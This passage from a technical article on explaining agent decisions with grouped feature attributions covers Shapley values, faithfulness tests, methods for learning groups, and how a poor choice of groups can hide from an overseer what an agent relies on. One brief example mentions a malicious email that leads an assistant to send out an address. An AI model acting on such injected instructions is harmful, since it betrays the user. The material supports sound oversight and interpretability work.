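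The second step retrieves a document, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and otherwise returns the opposite. The outcome is the average of these two results. The first and third steps are random and affect nothing. In the recorded run, the retrieval and the tool call both gave 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome when the agent redoes one step.

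| Step redone | Later steps run again | Later steps run again with the same random draws | Later steps kept as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Third (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If every step after the redone one runs again, the irrelevant first step looks as important as the retrieval, but only because the retrieval runs again too and may give a different result. Reusing the original random draws removes this error. The last column shows the retrieval's direct effect, without its influence on the tool call.

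A step can score zero and still have an effect, even with the same random draws. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of what was retrieved. Changing the retrieval then moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions. They cancel, as the two log fields do, so the total effect is exactly zero. Changing the retrieval while keeping the tool call as recorded reveals an effect of 0.25.

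A common precaution is to keep the record up to the change and rerun only what follows. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten retrieved documents at one step of a search and continues the run from there. It attributes every later difference to the missing document, which is valid only if the agent would repeat its original choices when rerun with the document in place. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids most of this problem by changing the context at one step and examining only that step's decision. This can explain a single action but not the outcome of the whole run.

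Many studies have a person or a language model read the finished record instead of rerunning the agent. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that this produces only a label, because nobody has tested whether changing the history would change the outcome. Rerunning is difficult in practice because an agent with real tools might send the same email or payment again. The overseer has to simulate the tools or stop the rerun before the action takes effect.

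Later components can also repeat information from earlier ones. If the assistant summarised the malicious email before acting on it, deleting the email leaves the summary in the context, and the assistant may still send the address. The email could then get a low score even though it led to the action. Saliency maps for Atari agents have the same weakness when they blur an object in only one frame. To test whether the information mattered, the overseer has to remove the email and everything the assistant wrote about it as one group, or rerun the assistant from the point where the email arrived.

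### Random outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent sends a reminder half the time, with or without a particular tool. If the overseer runs it once with the tool and once without, the two runs will differ half the time, and the tool will seem to matter. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that with random responses, estimated Shapley values no longer reliably satisfy efficiency, symmetry or the null-player property. It restores all three by saving one response for each subset of inputs and reusing it throughout the calculation. The scores are then consistent with the saved responses, but those responses may be unusual, so the useless tool could still receive a score. Averaging several runs per subset takes more computation but reduces the error caused by randomness.

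Turning off random word choice doesn't always make a model's responses repeatable. Mahale cites an experiment in which a model with this setting gave 80 different responses to 1,000 copies of one prompt, because the calculation depended slightly on how busy the server was. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. A simple check is to rerun the unchanged agent several times and ignore any effect smaller than the differences between those runs. *TRACER* (2026) also reduces the noise by giving the original and altered runs the same random seeds. Methods that compute the probability of a fixed response, such as TracLLM and agentic attribution, mostly avoid the problem, but they don't show what the agent would have done instead.

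### Which agent appears to matter

When several agents work together, an overseer may want to score the agents themselves. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, show that the answer depends heavily on what one does to an agent to measure its importance. They compare four interventions:

- removing the agent and running the system without it
- asking a language model to judge what would happen without it
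- replacing its underlying model but keeping its role, prompt and tools
- giving it an improved prompt, written by an automatic optimizer

An agent's score is the change in the system's success rate caused by the intervention, so a negative score for removal means the agent was useful. Lu and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores and Shapley values, as well as Owen values with the coordinating agent in one group and the workers in another. The four benchmarks covered crafting in a Minecraft-like game, office tasks, web research and programming. The teams had four or five workers, with or without a coordinator and with different rules about who could communicate. All agents used GPT-5.4 in the main experiments.

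The coordinator looked most important under removal, with the most negative Shapley value (−0.16 to −0.34) in every team that had one. Replacing the coordinator's model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. The teams needed a coordinator, but a different model could fill the role about as well.

The programming teams show the same difference. Only the coder agent could write the solution, so removing it had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64 in the teams without a coordinator. Improving its prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. A large removal score can therefore reflect the permissions designers gave an agent, and it is weak evidence of how much the agent could improve.

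Asking a language model to predict how a team would do without some of its agents is cheap but unreliable. On the crafting benchmark, judging every combination of agents cost $6.70, compared with $264.47 for running them. The judging models were wrong on 30% to 52% of individual tasks, mostly by predicting success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The predictions came closest to the real results for programming agents working independently, where a team without the coder would obviously fail.

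The way of averaging mattered less than the intervention. Rankings from leave-one-out and Shapley values had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention, and Shapley values used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens. The agreement was partly due to essential agents, such as a team's coder, which nearly any method would identify as important. Correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50 for the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Removing either one made little difference, so leave-one-out missed what each could contribute to a smaller team.

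Lu and colleagues then tested whether the scores, which are based on improving prompts, help people decide which agent to improve. They compared them with an earlier method that computes Shapley values by removing agents, then improves the prompt of the agent that seems most important. The table shows the average success rate after improving one agent's prompt, across all benchmarks and team structures.

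| How the agent was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from removing agents | 44.2% |
| Leave-one-out scores from improving prompts | 48.0% |
| Shapley values from improving prompts | 49.1% |

Prompt-based leave-one-out did almost as well as prompt-based Shapley values with 79% fewer attribution tokens, and it used 12% fewer than the removal method. The advantage of the prompt-based scores is expected because they measure the effect of the same new prompts that the researchers later apply, while an agent whose removal would stop the whole system may already have a good prompt. But the gains also carried over to 200 tasks per benchmark that were not used in the scoring.

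Attribution also depends on which output is measured. In a team of simulated medical specialists, Lu and colleagues replaced one agent's model at a time and measured both diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. The two measures ranked the agents in almost opposite orders. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement. Replacing the models of the three agents selected by ethics attribution scores raised the team's ethics score by 4 percentage points and preserved accuracy. Removing the top three agents by the corresponding removal scores instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

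## Testing a grouped attribution and learning the groups from the model

Lu and colleagues checked their scores by changing an agent and measuring the team's success again. Researchers usually test faithfulness similarly, by removing or adding parts of the input and comparing the change in output with the change that the scores predicted. When groups interact, removal tests and addition tests can favor different methods. Some researchers have therefore turned to finding better groups instead of better scores.

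### Deletion, insertion and correlation

You and colleagues define two kinds of error for single features, and the same definitions work for groups. Let $\alpha_G$ be the score that a method gives group $G$, and let $R$ be any collection of groups. The deletion error compares the predicted and actual effects of removing $R$ from the full input:

$$\text{DelErr}(R) = \Bigl|\,v(N) - v(N \setminus R) - \sum_{G \in R} \alpha_G\,\Bigr|$$

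The insertion error does the same for adding $R$ to an input that is otherwise at baseline:

$$\text{InsErr}(R) = \Bigl|\,v(R) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{G \in R} \alpha_G\,\Bigr|$$

A correlation test measures, across many collections of the same size, how closely the predicted drops in output correlate with the actual drops. Other tests use only the ranking of the groups. They remove or add groups from the highest-scoring to the lowest and record how fast the output changes. Huber and colleagues did this by revealing pixels to Atari agents. Ranking tests can favor methods that form large groups, because removing six numbers usually changes the output more than removing one.

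The next table shows the results of three simple tests on the driving example, with the car, the light and the log as groups. The last three columns give the average error.

| Method | Scores for car, light, log | Remove one group | Add one group | Remove all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 6, 6, 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Adding the group alone | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Group Shapley value | 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
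| Summed Shapley value | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ablation scores perfectly when the test removes one group, because ablation computes its scores the same way. Adding each group alone scores perfectly when the test inserts one group, and both kinds of Shapley value score perfectly when the test removes all the groups at once. A researcher could therefore make any of these methods look best by choosing the test.

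Correlation ranks the methods differently again. If the test removes one group at a time, ablation and the group Shapley value both have a correlation of 1 with the actual falls in the agent's output, and the summed Shapley value has a correlation of 0.87. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't show that the ablation scores add up to twice the agent's output.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an attribution with those scores correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But removing the two highest-scoring features together lowers the output by 14, while removing the two lowest-scoring ones lowers it by 19. They argue that such tests disagree because the meaning of an attribution's scores is left unspecified. A high score could mean that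 the output depends on a group or that the group is enough to produce the output, or it could be a prediction of how much the output will change. The overseer has to decide which of these matters.

Their main case is a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for explaining credit refusals to applicants. The procedure sorts an applicant's data into factors, computes a group Shapley value for each, and lists the factors with the highest values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The two interacting factors get 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting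 either listed one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

All these tests also try only a few of the values a removed group could take. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for sets of features that are provably sufficient, meaning the decision stays the same whatever allowed values the other features take. Suppose the driving agent brakes whenever its score is above 3. With only $d$, $c$ and $l$ present, the score is 6, so they pass an insertion test. But if $b$ also has its actual value while $a$ stays at baseline, the score is 2 and the agent doesn't brake. The smallest sufficient set is $\{d, c, l, a\}$.

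For a neural network that adds up separate functions of single features, the number of checks needed to find the smallest such set grows in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that if the network also contains interactions, even ones limited to a small fixed number of features, the worst case requires exponentially many checks under standard assumptions in complexity theory. They also give faster methods for networks whose interactions are sparse.

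### Interactions between groups cause the disagreement

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) proves that interactions between groups cause both the disagreement among methods and the disagreement among tests (XAI stands for explainable AI). It extends a framework from *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), which sorts methods by whether they count interactions with the rest of the input fully, partly or not at all.

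The dividends from the first section make the argument short. Say that a set of features $T$ crosses a group $G$ if it has members both inside and outside $G$. Each method in the table above gives $G$ the score

$$\alpha_G = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq G} I(T) + \sum_{T \text{ crosses } G} w_G(T)\, I(T)$$

The first sum contains everything $G$ does by itself and is the same for every method. The methods differ only in the weight $w_G(T)$ they give to interactions with other groups.

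| Method | Weight of an interaction that crosses the group | Car's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the group alone | 0 | 0 |
| Group Shapley value | 1 divided by the number of groups involved | 3 |
| Summed Shapley value | Share of the interacting features that are in the group | 4 |
| Ablation | 1 | 6 |

If inputs in different groups don't interact, the second sum is zero and all the methods give the same scores. The output is then the baseline output plus a separate contribution from each group, so removing or adding any set of groups changes it by exactly the sum of their scores. Every deletion and insertion error is therefore 0, the lowest possible.

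The driving example reaches this state with the groups $\{d, c, l\}$, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$. Ablation, the group Shapley value, the summed Shapley value and adding each group alone all give the groups scores of 6, 4 and −4. These scores correctly predict, for instance, that removing the first two groups lowers the braking score by 10, from 6 to −4.

This agreement depends on the methods using the same stand-in values. Changing the baseline for all of them would change the scores, but the methods would still agree. Conditional draws could make them disagree again, since such draws can make correlated groups interact. The groups may also fit one scene but not another. For example, an agent that ignores the log at a red light might combine it with the car's speed at a green one.

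### Merging the groups that interact

Laberge and Ahmad's procedure for finding better groups is called AGREED (Adaptive Grouping to REduce Explanation Disagreements). A summary of *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* on the site Paper Notes describes the steps.

1. Start with small groups, such as single features or square patches of an image.
2. Score each group by removing it and by adding it alone, and square the difference between the two scores.
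3. Take the group with the largest squared difference and estimate how strongly it interacts with each possible partner.
4. Merge it with the partner it interacts with most strongly.
5. Repeat until the total disagreement is below a threshold, or until a chosen number of groups is left.

In the driving example, $d$, $c$ and $l$ each score 6 when removed and 0 when added alone, so each has a squared difference of 36. The log fields have none. The procedure would merge two of the three traffic features, find that the pair still interacts with the third, and merge again. It would then stop, because the remaining disagreement is 0. (The group $\{d, c, l\}$ also gets a perfect 1 on the measure $Q$ that Zheng and colleagues use to judge proposed groups.)

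Comparing removal with addition alone makes sense because they are the two extremes: removal gives full weight to interactions between groups, and addition alone gives them none. Each also requires computing only two outputs per group. But a disagreement of 0 does not prove that the groups are separate. Suppose four components interact in a ring, with dividends of 1, −1, 1 and −1 between neighbours. Each component's two interactions cancel, so neither removing it nor adding it alone changes the output. Removing two neighbours together would still change it. Testing a few larger collections of groups after the search is therefore a sensible precaution.

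On artificial tabular data with known groups, AGREED and two existing methods recovered the correct partition. The researchers also applied AGREED to two models trained on a marketing dataset. As it merged features, disagreement between other pairs of attribution methods also generally fell, and several faithfulness errors approached 0. This is better evidence than a fall in the disagreement that AGREED minimises directly, although some improvement is expected when there are fewer groups to disagree about. Grouping helped less for a model made of deep decision trees, which can contain interactions among many features.

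For images, AGREED works on one picture at a time and merges only neighbouring patches. The researchers tested it on three image classifiers and compared it with fixed grids and QuickShift, a method that groups similar pixels. At the same average patch size, AGREED's patches had the least disagreement and the lowest error in predicting changes in output. The equal patch size matters because larger patches would reduce the disagreement anyway.

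### Splitting the model into separate parts

An earlier method, *Shapley Sets*, by Torty Sivill and Peter Flach, looks for groups that the model can't separate, meaning that its output isn't a sum of one function for each part. Two sets of features $A$ and $B$ interact if

$$v(A \cup B) - v(B) \neq v(A)$$

where $v$ is measured from the baseline output. The search tests one feature against all the others together. If it finds an interaction, it halves the other features and tests each half, continuing until it reaches single features to merge. The number of tests grows roughly as $n \log n$ for $n$ features. Each final group's score is the effect of adding it alone, which equals its group Shapley value if the groups really are separate.

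The halving search can miss interactions that need three features. In the driving example, $d$ interacts with the other four features together, and then with $\{c, l\}$. But it doesn't interact with either $c$ or $l$ alone when the rest are at baseline, so the search would leave $d$ by itself and end with five separate features whose scores add up to 0 instead of 6. The method can avoid this if it happens to compare recorded scenes in which the third feature is already active. Checking that the final scores add up to the output would reveal this particular failure.

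In tests on three artificial functions of seven features, *Shapley Sets* recovered all the groups and their values exactly. Single-feature Shapley values had average errors of 0.34 to 1.14. The comparison favored *Shapley Sets* because each feature's correct score was defined as the value of its whole group.

Another experiment used conditional draws and added an exact copy of one feature. The copy had no effect on the true output but received some of the credit, so the average error of the Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150. The error for *Shapley Sets* hardly changed (from 0.071 to 0.074), because the method grouped the copy with the original.

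Sivill and Flach also trained models on three real datasets, removed the highest-scoring item from each input and measured how far the prediction remained from the baseline. On the Boston housing data, that distance was 0.020 for *Shapley Sets* with independent draws and 0.046 for KernelSHAP, but *Shapley Sets* could remove several features at once while KernelSHAP removed only one. The groups found by *Shapley Sets* also depended heavily on the threshold for counting a difference as an interaction, especially with conditional draws. For a model that multiplies all its inputs together, the method returns a single group, which Sivill and Flach acknowledge is not a useful explanation.

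### Training a model to use groups

Another option is to build a model whose output is a sum of group scores. You and colleagues justify this approach by proving that single-feature scores can't pass all deletion tests when features work together. They consider a model that outputs 1 if all $d$ of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Adding up the deletion error over all subsets, they find that the smallest possible total grows approximately as

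$$e^{0.664d - 1.159}$$

They verified this by computer for up to 20 features and conjecture that it continues.

The three traffic features in the driving example show the same problem on a small scale. Giving each feature its Shapley value of 2 produces a total deletion error of 18 over the eight subsets. Giving each a score of 3 reduces the error to 12, the lowest possible with any three scores, even though the scores then add up to 9 instead of 6.

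The total error grows exponentially with the number of features $d$, but the number of subsets grows faster, so the average error per subset falls. With 20 features, the total error is about 180,000 across roughly a million subsets, or less than 0.2 per subset. The errors for particular subsets can still be large. For example, removing any one of the 20 features lowers the output by 1, while the scores that minimise the total error are only about 0.1 each.

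You et al. avoid the problem by giving each group one score, which counts only if all the group's features are present. They also let groups overlap. Suppose the driving agent braked by another 2 points whenever $l$ and $a$ were both present. A partition without interactions between groups would have to merge $d$, $c$, $l$ and $a$ into one group, but two overlapping groups, $\{d, c, l\}$ and $\{l, a\}$, would describe the two effects separately.

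Their Sum-of-Parts model has a component that reads the whole input and produces a set of masks, each of which keeps some features and hides the rest. An ordinary neural network processes each masked input separately. Another component gives each group $i$ a weight $c_i$, often zero, and the output is

$$y = \sum_i c_i\, y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the prediction from group $i$ alone. The researchers call these attributions faithful by construction because the weights and predictions are exactly what the model adds up. That is true of the final sum, but the model reads the whole image when it chooses the masks. A feature outside a group can therefore influence the output by changing which groups the model forms, and the group scores won't show this.

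The table gives the results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The other methods explain an ordinary classifier, so part of the difference may come from the models instead of the explanations.

| Measure | Sum-of-Parts | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.916 (ordinary classifier) |
| Insertion by pixel (higher is better) | 0.615 | 0.613 (SHAP) |
| Insertion by group (higher is better) | 0.640 | 0.630 (Grad-CAM) |
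| Deletion by pixel (lower is better) | 0.393 | 0.236 (Integrated Gradients) |
| Deletion by group (lower is better) | 0.284 | 0.301 (SHAP) |

Sum-of-Parts does slightly better than the other methods on both group tests, but it loses almost three percentage points of accuracy. It does much worse than Integrated Gradients when the test deletes single pixels.

In a case study, the researchers applied the model to weak lensing maps, which cosmologists make by measuring how matter bends the light of distant galaxies. They report that the groups helped astrophysicists discover something new about galaxy formation. This suggests that learned groups can be meaningful to experts, though it doesn't test faithfulness. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues), a later version of the work, describes a way to convert any differentiable model into one of this kind without group labels. For an overseer,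 the main drawback is that the converted model is a new one, so its explanations don't apply to an agent already in use.

### Dividing the situations instead of the features

An interaction can also disappear if one of its features stops varying. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce disagreement without merging anything. It divides the possible inputs into regions and computes the scores separately in each, using stand-in values from the same region.

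Their example is the model

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and $x_1$ averages 0. With independent draws, adding $x_1$ alone has no effect, because the positive and negative cases cancel. Removing it changes the output by $3x_1x_2$. If one looks only at inputs with $x_2 = 1$, both methods give $3x_1$, and for $x_2 = -1$ both give $-3x_1$.

GRANITE finds such regions by splitting the data repeatedly, as a decision tree does, choosing splits that reduce the disagreement between two methods. It generalises an earlier technique from *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, by Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, and works for groups as well as single features. It can also reduce the disagreement between independent and conditional draws. In the example, $x_4$ depends on $x_3$, so conditional draws give $x_4$ some of the credit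 for $x_3$, except within a region where $x_3$ is constant and has no credit to share.

For the driving agent, one could separate scenes with a red light from scenes with a green one. In the red-light region, every method gives the car a score of 6, $a$ a score of 4 and $b$ a score of −4. In the green-light region, the car scores 0. This keeps the car as a component that people recognise, and "the car matters when the light is red" describes the agent better than a score for "traffic" does. But the light scores 0 in both regions because its value never changes within a region, so it will seem irrelevant to an overseer who reads the scores without the definition of the region. More complicated interactions may need many regions, each with its own list of scores.

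### The price of agreement

The easiest way to eliminate disagreement is to put every feature in one group. In the next table, disagreement is defined as in AGREED, as the sum of the squared differences between the effect of removing each group and the effect of adding it alone.

| Partition of the driving example | Groups | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 5 | 108 |
| Car, light, log | 3 | 72 |
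| $\{d, c, l\}$, $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ | 3 | 0 |
| Everything together | 1 | 0 |

The last partition gives one score of 6 and passes every deletion and insertion test, but the overseer learns from it only that the agent braked. Merging $a$ and $b$ while keeping $\{d, c, l\}$ separate would also pass every test, but it would hide the effects of both log fields. Faithfulness tests alone are therefore not enough to choose a partition. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because both have three groups, and the groups taken from the model clearly do better on the tests.

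For real agents, the search will often produce large groups. Interactions form chains. If the car interacts with the light and the light with the log, a partition has to put all three in one group, even if the car and the log never interact directly. Neural networks also tend to have weak interactions among most of their inputs. The analyst then has to choose a threshold below which to ignore interactions, and a slightly different threshold could produce quite different groups.

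The groups may also mean little to people. Laberge and Ahmad end the slides for their paper by asking how to interpret a group's contribution. This is fairly easy for $\{d, c, l\}$, because one can plot how the braking score varies with three quantities, but it would be much harder for 40 numbers from six vehicles. Kim, You and colleagues propose three criteria for groups that people can interpret in *Evaluating Groups of Features via Consistency, Contiguity, and Stability*. A lack of interactions between groups doesn't guarantee any of the three. For instance, two distant patches of an image may interact strongly, and merging them would make a group that isn't contiguous.

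An overseer can often keep the familiar components and report their interactions separately. For the 13 components of the PlanT scene with a fixed baseline, removing each one and adding each one alone takes 28 runs of the policy, including one with all of them present and one with none. If a component's effect when removed differs from its effect when added alone, it must interact with another component, and further runs can find which. In the driving example, the list would be 0 for the car alone, 0 for the light alone, 6 for the car and the light together, 4 for $a$ and −4 for $b$. These entries add up to the output and show that the car and the light matter only in combination. The list stays short only if the agent has few interactions, since 13 components can form 8,178 combinations of two or more.

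## How the choice of groups can hide what an agent uses

Attribution methods take the overseer's groups as given, and Zheng and colleagues point out that there is little theory to guide how to form them. An overseer can therefore calculate every score correctly and still miss an input the agent relies on. Effects within a group may cancel out, a group may include an input that belongs elsewhere, a score may change because someone regrouped the other inputs, or an input may be in no group. Any of these problems can arise even when the groups are chosen honestly, and all four can occur in the driving example.

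The groups can also matter more than the scoring formula. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared more than 300 ways of explaining three image classifiers on 1,000 photographs. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 superpixels, and scored the pieces with five formulas, including those of LIME and SHAP. They then gradually covered the image and measured how much better the prediction held up when they covered the lowest-scoring pixels first than when they started with the highest-scoring ones. How they divided the image made a significant difference, but the formula made little. With thousands of random samples, the average results of four formulas were all between 24.0% and 25.8%. But with only 50 samples, LIME and SHAP reached 6.8% and two simpler formulas reached 16.0%, so the formula can still matter when there are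 few samples.

### Effects that cancel within a group

The groups $\{d, c, l\}$ and $\{a, b\}$ don't interact, and for the driving agent, ablation and both kinds of Shapley value give them scores of 6 and 0, respectively.

Yet the agent uses both log fields. If $a$ failed and fell back to its baseline, the braking score would drop from 6 to 2, and an agent that brakes whenever its score is above 3 would stop braking. If $b$ failed instead, the score would rise to 10.

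An overseer who took the score of 0 to mean that the agent ignores the log would expect neither failure to matter. Checking with a second method doesn't help here, because each of these methods combines the two fields' effects into one score.

### Inputs absorbed by another group

Field $b$ might record when the car ahead last braked, so an engineer could reasonably put it in the same group as $d$ and $c$. The table shows how this grouping affects the car's score.

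| Method | Car as $\{d, c\}$ | Car as $\{d, c, b\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 6 | 2 |
| Adding the group alone | 0 | −4 |
| Group Shapley value | 3 | −1 |
| Summed Shapley value | 4 | 0 |

Every score falls by 4, which is the effect of $b$. With the group Shapley value, the car now seems to discourage braking slightly, although without the car the agent would not brake for the light. An overseer would probably notice this odd result and look into it.

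Adding $a$ to the car's group instead would be harder to notice. The car's group Shapley value would rise from 3 to 7, but most people expect the car ahead to have a high score for a driving agent. If the engineer put both log fields in the car's group, its value would be 3 again, as if the log did not exist.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found a similar problem in a neural network that classifies scanned documents. They trained it on RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 pages in 16 categories. Models trained on this collection are known to rely on identification codes printed on the pages instead of the rest of the content. The researchers used LIME to explain the network's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, dividing the page in several ways. Superpixels, the usual choice, broke up the layout and often obscured the network's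 use of the codes. Groups based on the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text exposed it.

The text boxes also gave more consistent results. Between repeated runs on the same page, the rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.79 and 0.43 for the two kinds of superpixels. But the researchers already knew about the shortcut, and text boxes suit it because a printed code is text. A shortcut based on something the software doesn't recognise as text, such as a stain or fold, could still go unnoticed.

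### Regrouping the other inputs

The light's score can change even if the agent, the scene and the light's own group stay the same. When the car ahead is one group, the light has a group Shapley value of 3. If the overseer splits the car into distance and closing speed, three groups share the 6 points and the light gets 2. A team might make this split between two audits to get a more detailed report, and anyone comparing the reports could conclude that the agent had come to rely less on traffic lights.

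This effect is known in game theory as the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox. John Harsanyi, after whom the dividends are also named, pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse by bargaining as a member of a coalition than by bargaining alone. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, study bargaining in which nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. If there are $p$ coalitions and person $i$ belongs to one with $c_i$ members, then in the simplest case the Owen value and several other solutions give $i$ the share

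$$\frac{1}{p\,c_i}$$

The agent needs $d$, $c$ and $l$ together for its 6 points of braking, so the same formula gives the light 2 points with three groups and 3 points with two.

*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which strengthens the position of everyone outside the coalition. Similarly, the car has two places in the random order when $d$ and $c$ are separate, but only one when they are together.

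But merging does not always help outsiders. Chae and Heidhues show in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that forming a coalition can benefit its members when the bargaining is not purely all-or-nothing. Suppose an agent brakes with a score of 6 if its radar reports an obstacle or if both of its cameras do. If the cameras form one group, that group gets 3 and the radar gets 3. If the overseer separates the cameras, each camera gets 1 and the radar gets 4. An overseer therefore can't correct for regrouping by assuming that splitting a group always lowers the other groups' scores.

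Vidal-Puga's solution is to let coalitions make offers in proportion to their size. In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) reports that this is equivalent to a Shapley value between coalitions, with each coalition weighted by its number of members. The paradox then disappears for convex games, in which a player's contribution never shrinks as others join. In the driving example, the light would get 2 whether or not the overseer splits the car. But ignored features also count towards a group's size, so adding the car's color, which the agent ignores, would lower the light's score from 2 to 1.5. Vidal-Puga accepts that a player who contributes nothing can bring bargaining power to a coalition. That may be true of people, but it is a poor reason to give a group more credit for including a feature the agent ignores.

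Bergantiños and colleagues consider the paradox less important when people can't leave their coalitions. Features can't leave their groups either, so incentives to leave aren't a concern here. The problem for an overseer is that reports with different groups are hard to compare.

### What each score is protected against

Lee and colleagues want to rule out this effect altogether. Their players are training records instead of an agent's inputs, and $v$ measures how well a model performs after training on a set of records. If a buyer of data paid each supplier according to its group Shapley value, a supplier could earn more by posing as several. They prove that splitting a supplier's records into two groups raises the records' expected total value if the records are random draws from one source and the benefit of each extra record shrinks at a slowing rate.

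The researchers tested this by training an image generator on the logos of four brands, with 30 images each. When they split each of Google's and Sprite's sets into groups of 20 and 10 images, those brands' shares of the credit rose considerably. Both received more credit than Vodafone for images the model generated when asked for a Vodafone logo. Shares based on summed Shapley values stayed about the same.

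Another experiment used records of 442 diabetes patients, which the researchers grouped in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. For each age category (young, middle-aged and old), they added up the scores of all the groups that contained those patients. Young patients always ranked first with summed values, but with group Shapley values each category ranked first in at least one grouping. The model and the data were the same throughout, so an overseer who saw group Shapley values for only one grouping could have concluded that any of the three age categories mattered most, depending on the grouping.

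Lee and colleagues therefore add an axiom called faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the remaining records are divided. (This differs from the faithfulness of an attribution to a model.) They combine it with group versions of efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property, and prove that only the summed Shapley value satisfies all five. Their null-player axiom is weaker than the usual one. It guarantees a group a value of zero only if no part of the group ever makes a difference, so a group can have a non-zero value even if adding the whole group never changes anything.

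Chen and colleagues' result on re-encoding supports the group Shapley value instead, because that score does not change when an engineer records a component differently. The table compares what can change each score, assuming the stand-in values stay the same.

| Change | Ablation | Group Shapley value | Summed Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping the other features | No effect | Can change the score | No effect |
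| Re-encoding features within the group | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |
| Re-encoding features within another group | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |

Splitting the car's group leaves the light's summed score at 2, but recording the car with six necessary numbers instead of two lowers the light's score to about 0.9, as the last row shows. Lee and colleagues' axiom protects a score only while the list of individual players is fixed. They leave open a related problem for training data, where a supplier could gain credit by copying another supplier's valuable records.

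Their theorem shows that only the summed value satisfies all five axioms, and Chen and colleagues' examples show that re-encoding can change that value. So no score can satisfy all five axioms and also be unaffected by re-encoding. Ablation is unaffected by all three changes, but its scores don't add up to the output.

The argument for summed values is stronger for training data than for an agent's inputs, because a training record is a fairly natural unit, whereas an engineer can describe the same vehicle with two numbers or with twenty. For an agent, the group Shapley value is usually the better choice if the overseer keeps the same components from one report to the next. If the components have to change, the ablation scores of the components that stayed the same are the safest to compare.

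### Inputs that belong to no group

An input that the overseer leaves out of every group gets no attribution, as could easily have happened to the displayed score in Amidar. Suppose the overseer of the driving agent computes group Shapley values for the car, the light and field $a$, but overlooks $b$, which keeps its actual value in every run. The values are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, although the braking score is only 6 points above the baseline. The overseer can notice the omission by comparing this total with the effect of setting every input to its baseline, including the unlisted ones. But if they overlook both log fields, the car and the light get 3 each. The total is then 6, which matches that effect, so the overseer can't detect the omission this way.

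Putting everything that isn't on the list into one additional group is safer, as with the background of a game screen. Telnoff and colleagues tried something similar with their documents. When they used only the text boxes as groups, the insertion test gave 0.76, where higher is better. Adding the rest of the page as one more group lowered this to 0.18, most likely because the background had previously stayed visible throughout, so the test never measured how much the classifier depended on it. In the driving example, though, the additional group would contain the two log fields and score 0, so the overseer would still need to look inside it.

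An overseer can also leave out part of a feature by recording it too coarsely. If the observation records only whether a traffic light is green, no score can show whether the agent treats amber like red. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary choices of this kind affect SHAP scores. They used ensembles of decision trees and US survey data from Virginia to predict whether 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 a year and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance.

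They first grouped ages into ranges and trained a new model for each version. The rank of age changed by as much as 20 places for some people. (The income data had only eight features, but the model treated each category of a feature such as race as a separate input.) When age had been the most important feature for a person, it often fell by three to five places. These lower scores may well be correct, because a model that knows only someone's age range has less information about their age.

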